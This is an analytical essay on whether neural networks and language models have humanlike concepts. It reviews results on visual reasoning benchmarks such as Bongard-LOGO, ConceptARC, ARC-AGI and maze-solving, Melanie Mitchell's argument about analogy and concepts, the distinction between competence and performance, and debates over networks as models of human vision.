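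Their own puzzles use characters from the world's writing systems, and a single character can illustrate several concepts. A circle with a dot in it might stand for "one dot", "closed" or "symmetrical", and only the other characters in the puzzle show which one matters. The first author labelled more than 2,500 characters, with an average of 2.8 features each. Each puzzle has two rows of three characters, with the last one missing, and four possible answers. The training and test puzzles have no characters in common.

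Three networks that had done well on RAVEN scored between 28.9% and 31.1%, compared with 55.5% for people and 25% for guessing. A network that received only the answer choices scored 27.0%, so the choices alone provided little information about the correct answer.

To measure the effect of new characters, Spratley and colleagues used puzzles in which one feature stays constant along each row. The best network, Rel-Base, scored 52.2% when the training and test puzzles could share characters, but 34.5% when they couldn't. About two-thirds of its advantage over guessing therefore depended on familiar characters. The test puzzles were new in both cases, so testing a network on new puzzles made from familiar parts can greatly overstate how well it generalises.

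The modest human score suggests that some of the puzzles are unclear. One person chose and labelled all the characters, and Spratley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every puzzle has exactly one valid answer. On a "challenge" set, people scored 71.9% and the best network scored 31.7%. The team built this set from the half of the puzzle types where people had outperformed the networks most, so the selection accounts for part of the gap.

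### Drawing instructions in place of pictures

When a model fails a puzzle, it may have misread the pictures or failed to find the rule. Bongard-LOGO, a set of 12,000 computer-generated problems, lets researchers test for these separately, because each drawing comes from a short program. The program for a triangle, for example, draws a line and turns 120 degrees, three times over. Each problem shows six drawings that follow a rule and six that don't, and the solver has to decide whether a thirteenth follows the rule, which guessing gets right 50% of the time.

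In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) gave language models the programs instead of the drawings. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three kinds of problem. Free-form problems define the concept by a sequence of strokes, basic problems define it by combinations of standard shapes, and human-designed problems test transfer to shapes that people devised.

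| | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, drawings | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| 12 language models, programs | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| 12 language models, programs and the name of the rule | 79.3 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Four VLMs, drawings | 62.6 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Same four VLMs, programs and the thirteenth drawing | 62.4 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

Vaishnav and Tammet conclude from the first two rows that the main difficulty is extracting structure from a picture rather than reasoning about it. But those rows compare one model's results on drawings with the average of a dozen models on programs. The last two rows compare the same four models and show no gain. Adding the thirteenth drawing doesn't explain the lack of gain, since the four models did about equally well with programs alone. These VLMs may be too weak at reasoning to benefit from the programs. Testing both ways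 with a model that reasons well and accepts images would give a much clearer answer.

The third row also weakens the conclusion, because models given perfect descriptions of the drawings and the name of the rule still averaged 61.1% on human-designed problems. They should only have had to apply the rule, so something other than vision must be limiting them there.

The programs helped most with free-form problems, on which one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, reached 96.2%. A model given drawings has to work out the order and shape of the strokes, but a program lists them, so the model can compare the programs as text. Shuffling the strokes in the thirteenth program lowered average free-form accuracy from 78.1% to 58.0%. The models therefore used the order of the strokes as well as which strokes appeared, but they could have been matching sequences without forming a more general rule.

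In another control, Vaishnav and Tammet randomly reassigned the twelve examples to the "follows the rule" and "doesn't follow" groups. Free-form accuracy fell only to 70.6%. They explain that the shuffled groups can still suggest another rule that fits the thirteenth drawing. However, every random assignment is as likely as the same assignment with the labels swapped, so a solver that relied on the labels and treated both groups alike would average 50%. It is plausible that the models instead often answered "follows the rule" whenever the thirteenth program resembled several of the others, whichever group those were in.

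*Bongard-RWR+*, by Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, represents the abstract concepts of the original Bongard problems in realistic images instead of line drawings. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026) report that vision-language models (VLMs) still often fail to infer rules from pictures. They propose using a VLM for perception and expressing the rule as a logical program.

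### Sixteen concepts in coloured grids

In 2019 the software engineer François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet wanted the tasks to require only basic human knowledge, such as what counts as an object, how to count, and simple geometry.

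Solving one task is limited evidence that the solver has grasped the concept behind it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) also suggests that ARC may be too hard to be useful for research. ConceptARC therefore uses easier tasks, organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different" (a relation that was also hard for many networks trained on pairs of shapes). Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, or 480 test grids in total. The tasks vary in form and in how abstractly they use the concept, so a model that had learned "above" only for red squares should fail when the objects are lines or when there are more of them.

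An early study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), found a large gap between people and the two models. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute later tested models that reason before answering. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the group asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. The models received the grids either as text, with a number for each colour, or as images. People saw images and filled in the grid with an editing tool. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at a medium level of reasoning effort, with and without permission to write and run Python code.

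| | Text | Text and code | Image | Image and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 did slightly better than people, but the rules the models stated were less impressive. In one task, the highest and lowest objects disappear and the others stay. Claude stated this rule correctly. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two, which fits every example but gives the wrong answer for the test grid. The rule o3 stated, to delete all the smallest objects, doesn't fit the examples.

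In a second task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Numbers stood for the colours, and Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This shortcut happens to give the right grid, but it depends on the numbers. A person looking at the picture couldn't use it, because colours have no numerical order.

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. With text, even the best models captured the intended concept considerably less often than people did. With images, nearly all the models' finished grids were wrong, but a substantial share of their rules captured the intended concept. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the concepts with text and underestimate it with images.

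The image scores partly reflect how often the models misjudged the number of rows and columns, which makes the answer wrong whatever rule they found. They also reflect the test's requirement that every cell be right. A model that wrote each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a 100-cell grid completely right only $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of the time. Code helped o3 with images by letting it read the grid with image-processing software.

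A model may not have used the rule it stated, but its finished grid matched that rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined. The comparison with people is less complete, because the earlier experiment collected people's rules only for tasks they solved. Deciding which rule is "intended" also takes judgement.

For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts, partly because models could have trained on the published tasks. The program combines a layout (say, a yellow rectangle among red dots), a way of selecting objects ("those inside the rectangle") and an action ("turn them green"). Replacing "inside" with "above" gives a task about a different concept. The team reviewed 1,600 tasks by hand, each with three examples and ten test grids, and gave them to open models as text.

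The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63.5% of the test grids correctly. Its scores ranged from 83.3% for "centre" down to 40.3% for "order", 36.3% for "same and different" and 33.3% for "count". Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If the best model had known each task's rule either perfectly or not at all, it would have got all ten right on close to 63% of tasks. If it had succeeded on each grid independently with the same probability, the figure would have been about 1%. The actual result lies between the two, and part of the inconsistency may come from slips in writing out the grids. A model that always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would complete all ten correctly on only 35% of tasks.

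Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the tasks. These clustered mainly by the action required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models therefore often represented moving an object out of a box more like other movements than like recolouring a box's contents.

### Scores on ARC

ARC scores have risen quickly. Beger and colleagues report that the best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of a private set of tasks, well short of the 85% required for the main prize. A pre-release version of o3 then scored 76% on a different set with low effort and 88% with high effort. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

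ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of them, but the best model at the test's release in March 2026 scored 0.50%. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September. That score was obtained with the foundation's Standard harness, which connects every company's models to the games with the same software. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps from earlier moves. The score therefore depends on both the model and its supporting software.

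These results show that current models can solve some unfamiliar abstract puzzles. They don't show which rules the models use, because an ARC score counts only correct answers. Beger's team found the mismatch between answers and rules in models from 2025, and it may be smaller or larger in newer ones. The scores on the earlier versions also reveal little about vision, since nearly all ARC evaluations present the grids as text.

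### Mazes copied into text

A high score on pictures can also depend heavily on the text a model writes while reasoning. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pixel-art pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest route, or a statement that none existed. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 main mazes with a medium reasoning budget, 92 with a low budget, and only 15 with no reasoning.

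In their visible reasoning, the Claude models first write the maze out as a table of walls and open squares. They then try a route through the table, back up when they hit a wall, and try another. The "BFS" in the title stands for breadth-first search, a standard method that finds all squares one step from the start, then all squares two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The quoted reasoning looks more like trial and error than breadth-first search, but either way the search takes place in text.

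Rodríguez Salgado attributes the same strategy to every model. For GPT-5.5 the evidence is indirect, mainly that it solves more mazes when it can write more. When he forbade text grids and step-by-step search, GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes instead of 19, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a grid anyway.

With low reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 of 100 mazes from images and 80 when given the correct grid as text, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from images and 90 from text. This comparison keeps the model the same, unlike the main one on Bongard-LOGO, so it is good evidence that reading the picture was the main obstacle for these two models. In one case, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both read an 8×8 maze as 10×10, the same kind of error that spoiled answers on ConceptARC.

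Rodríguez Salgado argues that GPT-5.4 has the opposite problem, reading the pictures correctly but failing at planning. Without reasoning, it solved all eight mazes with few or no walls, but only one of 15 in the next group, where a quarter of the squares were walls. But an almost empty maze hardly tests whether a model can locate walls, so errors in reading could still explain some of the failures.

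GPT-5.5 solved four of ten much larger mazes, and three of those four had no route. It ran out of space on two others. On another three, it gave the right length for the shortest route, but the scoring rejected the route itself. The scoring accepts only routes on a stored list of at most 50 per maze, so it could reject a valid route if a maze had more than 50 equally short ones.

He also contrasts the models with people, who he says trace such mazes by eye in seconds, but he did not test any people, so the length of the models' written searches does not show how far they fall short of human performance. His mazes all lie on regular grids, so they are easy to write out as rows and columns. Loose lines of coffee beans have no grid, and a model using this strategy would first have to decide where the squares are.

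## Whether such failures show that a network lacks the concept

A model can solve a picture of a maze by copying the maze into a table and searching the table, without doing what a person does when looking at the picture. Whether the model has the concept of a maze depends on what counts as having a concept. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that gives a wrong answer about a log bridge may lack the concept of a bridge or may only have misread the photograph.

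### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell's argument that neural networks lack humanlike concepts amounts to this:

1. A system that has the concept of a bridge can extend it to new cases by analogy.
2. Neural networks can't extend it in this way.
3. So neural networks don't have the concept.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The conclusion is also limited to "humanlike" concepts, so a network might still have concepts of another kind.

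Mitchell uses "extension" to mean more than naming things. People can say what would happen if you drove across a raised drawbridge, or what lies on each side of a bridge across the gender gap. They can also make new bridges, such as by stretching a leg from a couch to a coffee table. An image classifier can do none of this, whatever it has learned, because its only output is a label.

### Definitions of a concept

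Hofstadter defines a concept as "a package of analogies", so in his view a system that makes no analogies has no concepts. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou describes a concept as an ability to produce endless different mental representations of a category, which would let a person imagine bridges unlike any they have seen. Mitchell calls a concept "a generative mental model that is part of a vast network of other concepts" in VentureBeat's *3 essential abilities AI is missing*.

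The VentureBeat article contrasts this with deep learning systems, which it calls discriminative, meaning they learn only what separates one category from another. That isn't true of image generators, which can draw a five-legged dog on request. But drawing isn't enough to meet Mitchell's definition, because a generator might produce a convincing raised drawbridge without being able to predict what would happen to a car on it.

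A much weaker definition requires only that a system sort ordinary cases reliably. AI researchers often say that networks learn concepts, and they may mean something like this. By this standard, a good ImageNet classifier has the concept of a bridge, and its failure on a log shows only that the concept is narrow.

Under the weak definition, even the network that sorted photographs by their blurred backgrounds would have the concept of an animal, because it did well on ordinary cases. A defender of the definition could add that the network must sort by the right features, but checking this requires testing it on unusual cases, such as a photograph of a lizard on sharply focused gravel.

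Mitchell's definition can be too strict, because some of the extensions on her list are conventions of English. The German word for the bridge of the nose is *Nasenrücken*, literally "nose back", and a German speaker who has never heard the English phrase still has the concept of a bridge. The log and the ants are fairer tests because they do what a bridge does.

Mitchell considers making an analogy necessary for having the concept involved, but not sufficient. An early program called the Structure-Mapping Engine takes logical descriptions of two situations, such as the solar system and the atom, and pairs up their parts according to how those parts are related. It was one component of a system that solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard test of matrix puzzles, although people had first divided the pictures into objects. Yet Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that such programs had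 no internal model of what "revolves around" meant.

### What Mitchell has said about networks since 2021

The premise that networks can't extend concepts has held up less well than the definitions. In her 2021 review, Mitchell wrote that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. In the Quanta interview that year, she said some people expected systems like GPT-3 to learn abstraction eventually, given enough data, and added, "But I don't think so." She also thought humanlike analogy would probably require a body.

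By 2023 she accepted that language models could make analogies "to some extent". She told Communications of the ACM that she had also seen evidence of GPT building simple internal models of situations, so she disagreed with scientists who called these systems only "stochastic parrots". But she was "pretty convinced" that GPT-type models would not solve the ARC puzzles very soon. The best program in the latest competition had solved 20% of them.

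That forecast failed within about two years, at least if o3, whose pre-release version did well on ARC, counts as a GPT-type model. Mitchell's group (Beger and colleagues) responded by examining the rules behind correct answers on ConceptARC. With text and code, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. However, the group couldn't classify about another 19% of the people's rules. If all of those had also missed the concept, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the comparison depends heavily on the missing data.

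Mitchell's latest statements are more tentative. In an interview recorded in July 2026 for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the host reminded her that she had said five years earlier that such machines can't transfer their brilliance to another domain. She replied that she had been talking about a program that played an Atari game. She said that large language models are "trained on everything", so in some sense they have nothing left to transfer, and that she did not know how to talk about transfer in that case. She also said that they are pretty good at combining ideas from different areas.

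Mitchell's 2021 claim still holds for a classifier that has seen only labelled bridges. For models trained on text and images from the web, she no longer asserts the premise outright, and now comes closer to saying that nobody has tested it properly.

### Failing a test despite having the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students. One does well in an exam by cheating, without knowing the material, while the other knows it but fails because of anxiety. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines should respect this distinction. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises his argument that differences in how experimenters present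 the task to people and machines can prevent performance from reflecting competence.

When tasks are shown as pictures, networks may fail because they misperceive the pictures. Given images and code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of ConceptARC tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. People also misname rotated objects when they see them for only 40 milliseconds, but misnaming a chair under those conditions doesn't show that they lack the concept of a chair.

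A model can also fail because of how it is prompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the question without any examples. The form of the answer can also cause failures. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, describes a study by Hu and Frank in which small language models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, although the probabilities they assigned to the sentences showed that they could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

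This defence needs a limit, because someone could blame any failure on the prompt or the picture. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. Anyone claiming hidden competence should therefore name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds reliably.

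The rules that models state on ConceptARC only partly meet this standard, because a single correct rule is weak evidence of a stable ability. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 text tasks three times, each model's rules fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the eligible tasks.

According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, psychologists use the distinction to question both successes and failures in people, but researchers who study language models use it almost exclusively to question successes. Voudouris and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for people can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate what AI systems can do.

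### Checks for a fair comparison

Studies of infants show how hard it is to tell whether someone is using a concept. Mitchell recounts a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, which seemed to show that they recognised helping. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only when helped. When the team made it bounce in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original team's lead author disputed this result with new experiments, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

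Mitchell wants AI researchers to test alternative explanations in the same way. She also recommends varying the test items, investigating how a system reaches its answers and analysing its errors. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski, who trained the deeper same-different network, published a checklist with colleagues in 2021 specifically for comparing human and machine vision. The table applies its five points to the experiment in which networks and people learned to pick which of two polygons had more sides.

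| Check | The polygon experiment |
|---|---|
| Isolate the property under test | It compared behaviour, but people and the networks differ in both design and experience, so it can't identify which difference matters |
| Give both the same conditions | People already knew what "more" means, while the networks had to learn it |
| Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms | Storing six combinations of shapes was sufficient for the training pictures, so comparing the numbers of sides was not necessary |
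| Test whether the mechanism generalises | It did this by doubling the number of sides, and both networks fell to chance |
| Resist human bias | Counting sides seems the obvious rule to a person, but the training pictures fitted other rules equally well |

The experiment also does not control for perception. A ten-sided polygon looks much like an eight-sided one, and a network's features may not distinguish them. An experimenter could train a simple classifier on those features to predict the number of sides. If the classifier succeeded on single polygons with six, eight and ten sides, poor perception would no longer explain the failure.

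The experiment is good evidence that these networks did not learn a general rule about "more", but much weaker evidence that such networks can't learn one, because nothing in the training pictures required a general rule.

### Networks as models of human vision

Vision scientists have a related dispute about whether networks recognise objects as people do. Many describe deep networks as the best available models of human object recognition. They point out that these networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and best predict people's errors and recordings of brain activity. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that this evidence doesn't support the claim.

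They object that a network can predict the brain's responses without using the same features as the brain. In typical test sets, the members of a category share several features. Faces, for example, tend to be alike in shape, colour and texture. A network that relied on texture could therefore predict the responses of a brain that relied on shape. To find out which features matter, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed.

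Bowers and colleagues add that a popular benchmark, Brain-Score, discards such evidence even when it is available. One of its data sets includes photographs and line drawings, which the original experimenters used to test the role of shape, but Brain-Score averages scores across the two. Suppose one network scores 0.9 on photographs and 0.3 on drawings, while another scores 0.6 on both. Both networks average 0.6, though only the first does worse on drawings than on photographs. Bowers and colleagues conclude from their own survey of controlled experiments that networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

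In one of the replies published alongside the article, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the whole approach. Later results support this. Early networks seemed insensitive to the arrangement of an object's parts, but by 2025 the best models came close to human performance on the visual anagrams. The failures still count against the individual networks, however, and since the approach can express any hypothesis, researchers have to choose a specific one before it can explain anything.

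In another reply, James DiCarlo and colleagues defended models that work directly on images, along with a common scheme for evaluating them. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that psychological models of vision typically can't identify objects in natural photographs. Each kind of model fails at what the other does well, so it is hard to say which is better.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of human object recognition. They distinguish predicting behaviour from explaining it. Networks often predict it very well but explain little, because researchers can't yet interpret the millions of connections that produce their decisions. But they acknowledge that vision may be too complicated for any simple model to predict well, in which case an accurate model would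 be hard to understand too.

None of this settles whether a network has the concept of a bridge. Wichmann and Geirhos limit their question to the fast sorting of objects into everyday categories, which covers labelling a photograph "bridge" but not working out that a log could serve as one. A network could match people at this task and still lack the concept in Mitchell's sense. It could also extend the concept to logs and ants by a process people don't use. That would make it a poor model of human vision, but it wouldn't show that the network lacked the concept.

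### Success without the concept

A correct answer can also mislead. A model may label a log bridge correctly because its training data contained a similar photograph with the right caption. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls the equivalent in language models "approximate retrieval", in which a model works out an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data without having the general ability. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the images most similar to the test images, though hardly anyone outside the large companies can do this with a leading model. In the experiment with sketches, removing such images lowered CLIP's accuracy by only about five percentage points.

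An easier method is to keep the task the same and vary how familiar its content is. Mitchell cites work that did this with text and found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was a string that rarely appears in training data. A similar test for ARC would change the numbers that stand for colours, which should make no difference to a model that has found a rule about shapes. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models have adapted too closely to the standard numbers.

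Relying on retrieval doesn't show that a network lacks a concept. Most people have seen a log bridge, or at least a picture of one, and that memory may be why they recognise the next one so quickly. A success that retrieval could explain is little evidence for or against the network having the concept.

### Results that would favour each explanation

Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the five-legged dog, also shows why failing an unfair test is only weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the concept, and a model without it would fail 95% of the time. If the pictures are so hard to read that a model with the concept would fail 70% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by 0.70/0.95, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%. If the pictures are clearer and a model with the concept would fail just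 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 10%.

Success is also weaker evidence that a model has the concept when its training data include similar pictures. If a model with the concept would succeed 90% of the time and one without it 5%, a success raises the probability that the model has the concept from 50% to 95%. But if similar training pictures would let a model without the concept succeed 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%.

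An experiment on bridges could take both problems into account. An experimenter could photograph a log across a stream and the same log lying along one bank, then make similar pairs with less likely objects, such as a violin bow or a row of spoons. The experimenter would ask the model whether a beetle could use the object to cross the water, and give credit only if the answers for both pictures in a pair were correct. The experimenter would also ask where the ends of the object are, and repeat the same questions with written descriptions.

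| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The model reports the ends correctly but fails on both pictures and descriptions | It can't extend the concept to these cases |
| It fails on pictures, misreports the ends and succeeds on descriptions | It misreads the pictures |
| It succeeds with logs but does worse the rarer the object is | It depends on similar training examples |
| It succeeds about equally with common and rare objects | It can extend the concept, at least to this kind of case |

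The descriptions would work better as lists of positions, because a sentence like "The bow reaches from one bank to the other" states the relation that the model is supposed to find. The experimenter would also have to repeat each question, since a model that is right about a pair in one run and wrong in the next doesn't meet the reliability requirement.

Measurements inside a model could add to this evidence, but they too are open to interpretation. Mondorf and colleagues found that their models grouped tasks more by action than by concept. They also report that a human annotator identified the intended concept in 96.75% of the tasks, but the annotator chose from a list of the 16 concepts, so the result doesn't show that people would group the tasks by concept unprompted. A model could also use "inside" to select the right objects even if that concept had little effect on how its representations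 cluster.

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumes that a model either has a concept or lacks it, which may be too simple. In the 2026 interview, Mitchell said she wasn't sure that there is any single notion of real understanding. Her example was language models that write a coherent short story and then often fail to answer questions about it. A model might likewise recognise from a written description, but not from a photograph, that a spoon could serve as a beetle's bridge.
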